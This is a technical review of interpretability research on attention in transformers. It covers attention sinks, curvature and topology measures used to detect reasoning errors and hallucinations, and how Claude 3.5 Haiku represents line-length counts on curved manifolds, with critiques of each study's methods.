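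Work on single layers fills part of that gap. An abrupt change in the first token explains why sinks and low entropy often start together, and why one intervention can remove both in Llama 3 8B. Shi and colleagues go further and attribute sinks to the massive activation rather than to softmax, but the early sinks in Qwen3-8B make that hard to accept as a general rule.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a weaker sink would be better. From layer 7 onwards, they masked entries of the first token's attention input by setting them to zero, starting with those that normalisation scales up most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of the entries weakened the sink and raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%. Masking all of them lowered accuracy to 37.9%. Full masking removes the first token's value as well as its key, so the drop may not come from losing the sink alone.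 When the model was fine-tuned with full masking, it averaged 62.2%, so it can mostly adapt to the masking.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, see sinks as reference frames, or fixed points for locating tokens relative to one another. They distinguish three arrangements. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use the first token, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa use both ends of the text, and Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 use several weaker reference tokens. Su and colleagues classify this "geometric anchoring" view separately from explanations based on softmax or activation outliers, and also cite code models that concentrate attention on structural marks such as line breaks.

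This account is most useful for explaining why sinks occur at different tokens in different models. Ruscio and colleagues found 120 specialised heads in Llama-3.2-3B, all focused on the first token, but only seven in Qwen2.5-7B, where commas were the target in 65.4% of cases. Yet Yang and Song found that Qwen2.5-7B forms a strong first-token sink around layer 4 on many prompts. The studies use different criteria, but Yang and Song's result makes it doubtful that Qwen2.5 generally lacks a central sink.

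Ruscio and colleagues attribute the first token's role in Llama partly to rotary position encoding, which leaves position zero unrotated. That can't be the whole reason, because under this encoding position affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens. The causal mask gives the first token a clearer advantage, since every later token can attend to it.

They also found a negative correlation between attention weights and the similarity of value vectors in Llama-3.2-3B (−0.30 in the middle layer). They interpret this as evidence that attention follows geometric organisation instead of meaning. But a heavily attended sink whose value vector points away from the others would produce the same correlation, whatever the sink's purpose. Stronger evidence for a reference frame would come from rotating the sink's embedding and checking whether the other tokens' positions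 relative to one another change predictably.

GPT-OSS also helps compare the explanations because each of its heads has a learned extra score in the softmax that can absorb attention without adding a vector to the output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found first-token sinks and massive activations in its middle layers, even though the model would have little need for a first-token sink if sinks served only to limit mixing. They suggest that the model uses the first token because, unlike the extra score, it can supply a constant vector to the other tokens.

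## What do curvature and topology add?

Ollivier-Ricci curvature combines attention weights and embedding distances in one number, and a theorem links this number to whether attention draws tokens together. Forman curvature takes less compute because it uses only attention weights. Adding it raised the average scores of four detectors of errors in mathematical solutions, but for two of them it beat simple attention statistics by less than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike measures such as effective rank and intrinsic dimension, persistent homology can find loops in a set of embeddings. The analogy between transformers and curved spacetime hasn't yet led to any predictions beyond those of ordinary geometry.

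### Moving one token's attention onto another's

A token's attention weights sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over tokens. We can picture a walker who stands on token i and steps to token j with probability αᵢⱼ. To compare two tokens, imagine the weights of the first as piles of sand lying on the tokens it attends to. Moving sand costs the amount moved times the distance between the two embeddings. Let W(i, j) be the lowest total cost of rearranging token i's piles into token j's, and d(i, j) the distance between the two tokens' own embeddings. The curvature is then

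κ(i, j) = 1 − W(i, j) / d(i, j)

This definition comes from Ollivier's *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces* (2009), which extends an idea from curved surfaces. Two travellers who set out side by side in the same direction get closer on a sphere (positive curvature), drift apart on a saddle (negative curvature), and stay the same distance apart on a flat plane (zero curvature).

For example, two tokens might be a distance of 1 apart, with no causal mask, and each might give a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. Turning one token's attention distribution into the other's means moving 0.4 of the weight over a distance of 1, so the curvature is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The curvature would be 1 if the two distributions were identical and 0 if each token attended only to itself.

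If the projected values equal the embeddings, the transport cost W also limits how far apart the head's outputs for two tokens can be. With the two tokens at 0 and 1 on a line, for example, the outputs are 0.3 and 0.7, and the distance between them equals W, which is 0.4. But negative curvature doesn't guarantee that the outputs move apart. Suppose four tokens lie at −10, 0, 1 and 10. The token at 0 attends only to itself, and the token at 1 splits its attention evenly between the tokens at −10 and 10. For the tokens at 0 and 1, W is 10 and the curvature is −9, yet both outputs are 0.

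The skip connection also affects the distance between tokens. Adding the outputs 0.3 and 0.7 to the embeddings 0 and 1 gives 0.3 and 1.7, so the tokens end up 1.4 apart despite their positive curvature. They end up closer than their original distance of 1 only if a later step shrinks the vectors. For instance, halving both would leave them 0.7 apart.

### Curvature and contraction in GPT-2

*Modern aspects of Markov chains* (2025) explains that a lower bound on curvature is equivalent to a contraction of distributions. If every pair of tokens has a curvature of at least 0.6, one step of attention reduces the transport distance between any two distributions over the tokens to at most 40% of its previous value. This guarantee fails if even one pair has negative curvature.

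Khan's *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers*, presented at ICLR 2026, applies this theory to attention heads. It derives bounds from the curvature, with positive curvature implying contraction and negative curvature implying expansion. For GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, Khan estimated the lower end of the curvature values in each layer and tested directly whether attention brought random distributions closer together. Attention became more contractive with depth.

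The direct test matters because a low quantile of the curvature can be higher than the minimum, so it can't establish that the theorem's condition holds. Even where the condition holds, the theorem covers only one attention step, measured with the distances in that layer. The next layer starts from new embeddings that also include the MLP's output. The distributions can therefore contract in every layer while the embeddings stay distinct, whereas in the simplified models all tokens eventually cluster.

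Attention sinks could explain part of the trend. If two tokens each give 90% of their attention to the first token, at most 10% of the weight has to move, whatever the two tokens mean. But a sink with a very long embedding can have the opposite effect. Suppose two ordinary tokens have embeddings of length 10 at right angles, 14.1 apart, and the sink's embedding has length 1,000. If one token gives the sink a weight of 0.80 and the other 0.78, the difference of 0.02 has to move a distance of about 1,000. This adds about 20 to the transport distance, so the curvature is −0.4 or lower. The result therefore depends heavily on whether researchers use the raw embeddings or the normalised copies that the heads receive.

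Ollivier-Ricci curvature can also be calculated without using attention. *HELM* (2025) links each final-layer embedding to its nearest neighbours and has the walker move to each with equal probability. The resulting curvatures in decoder-only models were negative and varied widely, but they describe only how the embeddings are arranged. *Text Has Curvature* (2026) points out that such measures describe a graph the researcher has chosen, not the text itself.

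### Counting components and loops

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by linking all pairs closer than a threshold and raising the threshold step by step. It records when separate components merge (H₀) and when loops appear and get filled in (H₁). *TIPS* (2026) applies it to the token embeddings of a question at one layer, and fills in a triangle between three points as soon as all three distances are within the threshold.

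Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 show how this works. Below a threshold of 1, each point is a separate component. At 1, the sides connect them into a single component with a loop around the empty middle. At 1.41, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. The loop's lifetime is 1.41 − 1 = 0.41. Researchers usually interpret long lifetimes as structure and short ones as noise.

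The merging distances add little to the tools already described. They are the link lengths in the shortest tree that joins all the points, the kind of tree Hewitt and Manning built from their probe's distances. Loops are more informative. An open wire and a closed ring both have intrinsic dimension 1, but only the ring has a long-lived loop.

The meaning of a loop depends on what the points represent. In *TIPS*, each point is a token. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), each point is the whole attention matrix of one head, so a loop would be a relation among heads. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks components and loops across layers in graphs of the strongest attention links, using a version of the method that allows links to disappear as well as appear.

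Khan treats tokens as points and measures distances by the walk, so two tokens are close if walks that start from them lead to similar places. In both GPT-2 models, the lifetimes of loops shrank with depth while the coarse pattern of components persisted. The shorter lifetimes may partly restate the contraction result. If all distances halve, the loop in the square lasts 0.21 instead of 0.41, although the shape is the same. Lifetimes would have to shrink relative to the typical distance in the layer to show that the shape itself becomes simpler.

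### Forman curvature from attention weights alone

Ollivier-Ricci curvature requires solving a transport problem for every pair of tokens, which is expensive for long texts. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore used directed Forman curvature, which has a simple formula. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer, removed each token's weight on itself, and assigned each link the number w = −ln α, so that strong attention has a small w. For token i attending to token j, the curvature is

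F(i, j) = 2 − √wᵢⱼ (Σ 1/√w over links into i + Σ 1/√w over links out of j)

The links into i come from later tokens that attend to i, and the links out of j go to the tokens j attends to. The formula compares the attention on one link with the attention on the links before and after it. A weak link between strong ones has low curvature, which could indicate a bottleneck in the flow of information.

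| Attention on the link | Neighbouring links | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One on each side, each 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | One on each side, each 0.5 | −1.65 |
| 0.1 | Five on each side, each 0.1 | −8 |

The last link in the table has by far the lowest curvature because it has more neighbouring links, although it is no weaker than they are. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that negative curvature doesn't prove there is a bottleneck, let alone an error. The formula doesn't use embedding distances.

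### Finding the first wrong step in a solution

Kim and colleagues tested whether Forman curvature helps find errors in ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. They used 1,994 solutions with 14,906 steps, written by seven Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. The solutions covered 22 pairings of a model with one of the benchmark's four problem sets, and the researchers trained separate detectors for each pairing.

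There were four types of detector. The first was a linear classifier that used the spectral statistics from Noël's *Geometry of Reason* (2026), which treat the embeddings as a signal on the attention graph. One of these statistics is the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of attention weight times squared embedding distance, so it also combines attention and distance, but without curvature. Noël found that embeddings varied more smoothly along attention links in valid proofs than in invalid ones, across seven models. The second and third detectors, a linear classifier and a small neural network, used the final-layer embedding of the step's last token. The fourth, ReProbe, is a small transformer that reads the embeddings of all the tokens in a step.

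The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions with no step flagged and the share of incorrect solutions whose first flagged step is the marked error. The researchers compared curvature with two simpler additions to the detector. The first was quantiles of w, and the second was a set of three attention measures: the entropy of the weights, their concentration, and the weight on the first token.

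| Detector | Original input | With quantiles of w | With three attention statistics | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics, linear | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Last embedding, linear | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Last embedding, neural network | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

Curvature gave the highest average score for every detector, but its lead over the better of the two simple additions ranged from 0.037 for ReProbe to less than 0.001 for the neural network. On some problem sets, a simple addition scored higher than curvature. For example, with the spectral classifier on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the quantiles of w scored 0.336 and curvature scored 0.321. For ReProbe, curvature scored highest on all four sets.

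The significance tests compare curvature only with the original input, not with the simple additions. The gain from curvature was significant for ReProbe (p = 0.0011) and the spectral classifier (p < 0.001), but not for the neural network (p = 0.48). The linear classifier's p-value of 0.044 would not be significant after correcting for four tests. Different models also solved some of the same problems, so the 22 combinations aren't independent. Results for the smallest combinations are unstable. For example, on GSM8K solutions by Qwen2-1.5B, only four of which were fully correct, curvature lowered ReProbe's score from 0.372 to 0.232.

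Text length is another possible explanation. The sums in the formula include every neighbouring link, so curvature tends to become more negative as the text grows. In an incorrect solution, the marked error always comes after the steps labelled correct, because the researchers left all the steps after it unlabelled. Length alone could therefore help a detector tell errors from correct steps. The quantiles of w also change with length, but much more slowly. Kim and colleagues didn't test length on its own.

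Adding curvature takes fairly little time, about 21 milliseconds per step, or 18% of the model's forward pass. Most of those 21 milliseconds are spent extracting the attention weights.

### Detecting hallucinations

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha et al., 2026) used Forman curvature to look for signs of false answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which contains real search queries. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human check in 87 to 92% of sampled cases.

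On NQ-Open, hallucinated answers had lower average curvature in most heads of the last five layers of Llama and Mistral. In Phi-4 and Qwen, this held mainly in the last layer. The curvature formula uses the attention weights themselves, whereas Kim and colleagues used the logarithms of the weights. They avoided the raw weights because a neighbouring weight of one in a million would then count a thousand times as much as a weight of 1, so tokens that receive almost no attention would dominate the sums.

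The hallucination detector uses the entropy of each head's attention and three percentiles of "outgoingness" instead of the full curvature. Outgoingness is the sum of two tokens' outgoing attention weights. Each token's weights sum to 1, so its outgoing weight to others is 1 minus its weight on itself. Outgoingness therefore depends only on how strongly the tokens attend to themselves, not on how widely they spread the rest of their attention.

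Jalilifard and colleagues justify entropy as a stand-in for curvature by arguing that evenly spread attention raises both. Their Llama results don't fit this argument, since hallucinated answers had lower curvature but more evenly spread attention. Longer answers could produce both effects, because they give each token more neighbours. The researchers note that raw curvature depends on length.

The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, ranged from 73.5% to 85.3% across 16 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature. The detector beat both baselines in 13 of them. Its average lead over the better baseline each time was about 1.3 percentage points.

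One baseline, EigenScore, generates several answers and measures how much they vary. The other baseline uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the attention weights. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the causal mask makes this matrix triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is a score for the attention a token receives, minus the token's attention weight on itself. Comparing the detector with this baseline therefore compares two sets of simple attention statistics, and it can't show whether curvature adds anything.

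Jalilifard and colleagues attribute hallucinations in all four models to impaired sharing of context. But Llama and Mistral spread their attention more widely when they hallucinated, while Phi-4 and Qwen attended more to the current token. The explanation is hard to refute because it covers both of these opposite patterns. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't separate poor sharing of context from missing knowledge or ordinary attention sinks.

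### Is the embedding space curved like spacetime?

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) compares transformers with general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime and so bends the paths of light and matter. In this analogy, attention scores define the metric (the rule for measuring distances), attention carries information between tokens, and each layer is a step in time. The paper argues that if the analogy holds, a token's path through the layers should bend.

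One study measured the turning angles in the path of one word from each of 100 sentences through the layers of BERT and related models, and compared them with random paths that had the same step lengths but random directions. In BERT-base, 45 of 1,100 angles fell outside the range of 80 to 100 degrees, and in BERT-large 633 of 2,300 did. The random paths had almost none. The real paths were also longer relative to the straight distance between their ends, with a ratio of 5.29 in BERT-base against 3.42 for random paths. The smallest DeBERTa model was an exception, with a slightly lower ratio than its random paths.

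These results show that layers don't move tokens in random directions, but they don't show that the space is curved. The random paths lie in flat space and still turn by about 90 degrees at every step. The test counts both unusually small and unusually large angles as evidence of curvature. In BERT-large, 527 of the 633 extreme angles were below 80 degrees, so the path was straighter at those points than a random path.

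The mathematics has a similar gap. If a head's query-key matrix M serves as the metric, it is the same at every point, and a constant metric describes flat space. A map with different scales for north–south and east–west is still flat. Di Sipio and colleagues get a nonzero curvature term by treating the score between two tokens as a component of the metric, but a metric's components correspond to pairs of coordinate directions, not pairs of tokens. Normalisation could make the metric vary, but they leave both normalisation and the MLPs out of their derivation. They acknowledge that M doesn't define a true metric and that they can't observe the curvature directly.

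Their last experiment is modelled on the measurements of how the Sun deflects starlight, made during the 1919 solar eclipse. It used 50 sets of sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday". Removing "river", which settles the meaning of "bank", changed the final embedding of "bank" in BERT-base by a cosine distance of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for removing "yesterday". The average difference in turning angle was 0.05 radians for removing "river" and 0.02 for removing "yesterday". Removing the word that settles the meaning also had the larger effect in the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa.

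In this example, "river" stands directly before "bank", so removing it also changes the position of "bank" and its nearest neighbour, while removing "yesterday" changes neither. Replacing "river" with a neutral word such as "old" would be a better control. Even with that control, any model that mixes context into embeddings would show a larger change when a relevant word disappears. The eclipse was a stronger test because Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's did. A comparable test for transformers would calculate the bend from the proposed metric and check whether the predicted bend matches the observed path better than the ordinary sum of attention and MLP outputs does.

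## Can attention heads compute with the shapes that embeddings form?

Attention heads can compute with these shapes in at least one case. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, its embeddings represent the number of characters in the current line along a curve, and certain heads rotate this curve relative to a second one to measure how much room is left. Replacing one point on the curve with another changes the model's prediction, which shows that the model uses the curve. It's unclear how common such computation is. A later study looked for it in three open models, but its measure can't detect a pure rotation. Small transformers that track probabilities have a curve ordered by uncertainty, but removing a similar direction from a language model barely changed its predictions.

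### Counting characters on a curve

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word doesn't fit, but its input tokens aren't labeled with their length in characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the model, and first published the study in October 2025.

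In the researchers' main example, a line holds up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should break the line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would fit. For larger tests, they removed all line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

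A linear probe on the embeddings after layer 1 predicted the character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985). The counts could still lie on a curve rather than a straight line, because a linear probe also works on a helix if it reads the height. To see the shape, the researchers averaged the layer 2 embeddings of all tokens with the same count, from 1 to 150, and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions held 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three.

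The curve describes averages, and individual tokens scatter around it. Probes trained to predict the exact character count had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the model uses this subspace. First, they set each embedding's component in the subspace to zero. The prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size, but they show the effects only in charts. Second, they edited the embeddings of the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt in three neighbouring early layers, subtracting the average embedding for the true count and adding the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to switch the model's prediction between "aluminum" and a line break.

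The substitution is a more specific test than removing a subspace, which could hurt the model's performance for many reasons. Moving the embedding to another point on the curve made the model behave as if the line had a different length.

### Rotating one curve against another

The model also needs the line width. The embedding of each line break carries the length of the line it ended, and these widths form a second curve. A head can therefore compare the current count i with the width k by attending from the current token to an earlier line break. The attention score needs to be high when k is slightly larger than i.

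A circle shows how a single matrix can do this. Place the count at the angle ωi and the width at the angle ωk, so that the two embeddings are

x = (cos ωi, sin ωi) and y = (cos ωk, sin ωk)

Let the query-key matrix turn y back by an angle δ and multiply it by β. Both embeddings have length 1, so the score is

s = β cos(ω(k − i) − δ)

The score is largest when k − i = δ/ω. With 2 degrees per character and a rotation of 10 degrees, the score peaks when 5 characters are left, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If the counts lay on a straight line, the score for a given width would be a linear function of the count, so it could only rise, fall or stay level, without such a peak.

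One circle gives a very broad peak, with the score at 10 characters left still at 98% of the maximum. Adding a second circle with 10 degrees per character sharpens the peak. In the table, the matrix rotates the second circle by 50 degrees, so both circles peak at 5 characters left. The score is 10 times the average of the two cosines, and the other tokens together count as much as a single token with a score of 9.

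| Characters left | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average | Attention weight on the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 23 | 0.81 | −1 | −0.10 | less than 0.01 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

The fast circle completes a turn every 36 characters, so the average rises again at 41 characters left. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in Haiku and call it ringing. The cosine between two embeddings is positive for neighbouring counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for those further away. Softmax removes most of the unwanted effect, as the last column shows.

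Ringing comes from fitting many distinguishable points into few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, 150 points on a ring can be arranged so that each resembles only its neighbours. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest frequencies, which produces the ripples. Haiku's curve is close to such a combination of circles, since circular components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of PCA directions. This matters for the mechanism because a single matrix can slide such a curve along itself, which isn't possible for most curved shapes.

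To check the real heads, the researchers trained one set of probes for the 150 counts and another for the 150 widths. In the residual stream, each count matched the equal width best, but the cosines never exceeded about 0.25. After the query and key matrices of a "boundary head" transformed both sets, the best cosines were close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. So the boundary head, too, attends strongly across dissimilar embeddings. In the circle model, the head's singular directions wouldn't explain this, because a rotation's singular values are all equal.

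A single head's weight doesn't show which side of its peak the input is on. In the table, 0 and 10 characters left give the same weight. A second head with its peak at 10 would give them different weights, 0.01 and 0.73. Haiku also combines heads this way. One of its boundary heads gave similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters left, but others in the layer had different offsets. Each head's output varied almost along a line, while their sum followed a curve in two dimensions with roughly even spacing. Two directions held 92% of the variance in the number of characters left. Removing this plane again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and substituting another number changed the prediction for "aluminum".

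### From characters left to a line break

The last step compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, the average embeddings for these two quantities lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If i characters left add i units along one axis and a word of length j adds j units along another, each case is a point (i, j), and the straight line i = j separates words that fit from words that don't. If both quantities added to the same axis, a 10-character word with 8 characters left would give the same sum as an 8-character word with 10 characters left, although only the second word fits.

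On real text, a flat boundary calculated from the averages separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors occur when the model predicts a different next word from the one in the text. The boundary also doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

### How heads build the curve

The model has to compute the character count from the lengths of the tokens. The first attention layer estimates it with several heads that use the previous line break as an attention sink. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the line break. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its weight on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far.

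One of these heads attends to the line break for about four tokens, and its output during those tokens points towards counts of 5 to 20. After that, its output points towards a count of about 40. It adjusts this estimate downwards if the recent tokens are short and upwards if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the line break at different distances from it.

The average output of each first-layer head lay almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs formed a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97. Attention affected the count four times as much as the MLPs did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

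These heads are also relevant to the dispute over whether attention sinks are idle. The share of attention that goes to the sink is a measurement that later layers use. This may be specific to line breaks, where counting has to restart.

### Visual illusions

If the explanation is right, distracting the counting heads should make the model misjudge the length of a line. The researchers searched other texts for tokens that attract these heads and found the string "@@", which separates excerpts in listings of code changes. They inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break as before.

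To test whether any odd string might have this effect, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely token. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those resembled code or separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the usual target tended to disrupt the prediction more. The "@@" string also misled the model when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

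This is good evidence because the researchers derived the prediction from the behaviour of specific heads before they tested it. Distracting a head shows that attention to the line break matters for the count, but it doesn't show that later heads rotate the curve.

### One curve or ten features?

The character count can also be described with sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 10 million of these features, which are directions chosen so that a small number of them can reconstruct any embedding. Ten of them respond to the character count, each within its own range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases.

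For most counts, two neighbouring features are active and their relative strength gives the position between them, so the features act as markers along the curve. Reconstructing the embeddings from these ten features alone reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks near each feature. Dictionaries of different sizes placed the markers in similar ranges, so they don't seem to be an accident of one dictionary, though some features split into versions for different line widths.

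Curves describe the boundary heads more simply than features do, as a single rotation rather than a long list of interactions between count features and width features. However, drawing the curve requires knowing the variable, because someone has to average the embeddings at each count. This works for counts and dates but not for concepts without an obvious scale. For the part of the task that predicts the next word, the analysis relied on features alone.

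Features also led them to the right variables. They had first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions but made little progress. They had probed for a mixture of position and line width that the model doesn't represent separately, and hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. Once they knew the variables, they could label every token exactly, make artificial texts of any width and substitute one count for another, which few properties of language allow.

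The researchers recommend studying tasks that models perform very well because the mechanisms are likely to be cleaner, so their success on this task is only weak evidence about messier ones. They also left open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles uncertainty about the count. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the interventions because the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku aren't public. The team shared diagrams of active features for a line-breaking prompt in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but these don't show that heads in those models rotate curves.

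### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, looks for similar geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. It studies four kinds of ordered quantity: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number in powers of ten.

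As in the line-breaking study, they averaged the embeddings for each value and applied PCA. For bracket depth and table columns, one direction held more than 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers of all three models. The averages for number size needed four or five directions and showed no clear order, although a linear probe could partly predict the size.

They then measured how much each head distorts the arrangement. Their "twist" score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating the averages in the residual stream and the distances separating the same averages after the head's query matrix transforms them. The table gives the highest score of any head.

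| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Size of a number | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Qwen3-4B scores 2.4 to 3.8 times as high as the Gemma models on indentation and numbers (the paper's text gives 4 to 10 times). Its most distorting heads kept the levels of indentation roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, but not the sizes of numbers, where the correlations were at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that only the indentation heads compute with the geometry as Haiku's heads do. With six levels of indentation, however, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

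The twist score can't test for the mechanism found in Haiku. A pure rotation preserves every distance, so a head that only rotates its curve would score 0, while a high score shows stretching or flattening. The score also uses only the query matrix, but a boundary head works by aligning a curve of queries with a curve of keys.

Massive activations could explain some of Qwen's high scores. For indentation, the first direction's share of the variance reached 98% in Qwen but at most 64% in the Gemma models. Shi and colleagues found that the embeddings of first tokens become extremely long at layer 7 of the Qwen model. If the average for one indentation value includes these tokens, it could lie far from the other averages, which could produce the 98% share. A query matrix that largely ignores this direction would then change the distances considerably.

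According to Bassi and Tomar, the curve for bracket depth is already present in the input embeddings of all three models. Its first direction held 65 to 78% of the variance there, and no head distorted the curve much. They attribute the curve's early presence to token identity, but an opening bracket has the same input vector at every depth, so token identity could reflect depth only to the extent that some tokens are more common at certain depths.

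The evidence for a curve is also weak. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly separate. That outlier could account for the first direction's large share even if the other depths are not in order. Classifiers for bracket depth correctly labeled at least 99% of the training tokens but only 53 to 57% of new ones.

In a final test, the researchers replaced each embedding's component along the three leading directions with that of a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a probe's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.43, while the same replacement along random directions made no difference. The probe therefore depends on the three leading directions, as expected, since they best separate the averages. The researchers didn't measure the effect on the model's own predictions, so this is a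 much weaker test than the substitution of counts in Haiku.

### Uncertainty on a curve

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks allow a stricter check, because the correct probabilities are known at every step. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters on random one-to-one mappings between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After k − 1 pairs, Bayes' rule gives each unused output the same probability, so the entropy of the correct prediction is

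H = log₂(20 − k + 1)

After 16 pairs, for example, four outputs remain and the entropy is 2 bits. The transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, while a network of MLPs with about as many parameters was off by 1.85 bits. In a second task, another small transformer had to infer a hidden state that changes at random. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

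These models behave almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The evidence on how their geometry achieves this is less conclusive. Agarwal and colleagues report that the keys of different inputs in the first layer are nearly orthogonal. This would be useful because a query could then select one input without raising the scores of the others. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors with 192 entries. But the expected value for independent random directions in d dimensions is about

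√(2 / (πd))

which is 0.058 for 192 entries. Measured against that, training made the keys only slightly more orthogonal than chance. In the second task, the average cosine was 0.061. If those keys have 256 entries, the width of that model, chance would give 0.050, so they are slightly less orthogonal than random vectors.

In deeper layers, queries lined up more closely with the inputs that were still relevant. After 100,000 training steps, the attention outputs for nearly certain predictions were bunched together. By 150,000 steps, they had spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the correct prediction. The attention maps hardly changed in that time, but predictions late in the sequence became more accurate. The researchers infer that attention settles first and the values then become more precise.

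The order along the curve may simply reflect position, since these models add a learned vector for each position. As long as no input repeats, the correct entropy in the mapping task depends only on the number of pairs so far, so a curve ordered by position would look the same as one ordered by uncertainty. In the hidden-state task, uncertainty rises and falls with the observations, so a curve ordered by entropy there would be better evidence that the order reflects uncertainty.

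Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, explain why attention might settle before the values. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i, and let bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ, where vⱼ is token j's value. The gradients for scores and values are

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − Σₘ αᵢₘ bᵢₘ) and ∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

Suppose a token gives two others a weight of 0.5 each, and b is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The score gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so training lowers the first score and raises the second. If b is 0.2 for both, both gradients are zero and attention stops changing, but the values keep changing because each still has a gradient of 0.5uᵢ.

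Under these equations, attention can settle first, but it doesn't have to. When the weights are unequal, the values move by different amounts, which makes the b terms unequal, and the scores start changing again. The derivation also covers only a single head without skip connections or normalisation. In a simulation with five random starts, training with a learning rate ten times as high for the values reached the ordinary method's final loss in 430 steps on average instead of 1,000. No run raised all the learning rates together, so the speedup may come simply from the higher rate.

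### Does the same geometry appear in production models?

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for these patterns in models from the Pythia, Phi, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For the keys, they compared the columns of the key matrices instead of the keys of actual tokens. The average absolute cosines ranged from 0.034 to 0.18 in most layers. They report higher values, 0.35 to 0.45, for untrained models, but random vectors of the same dimension would have cosines of only 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the trained columns are therefore less orthogonal than random vectors would be.

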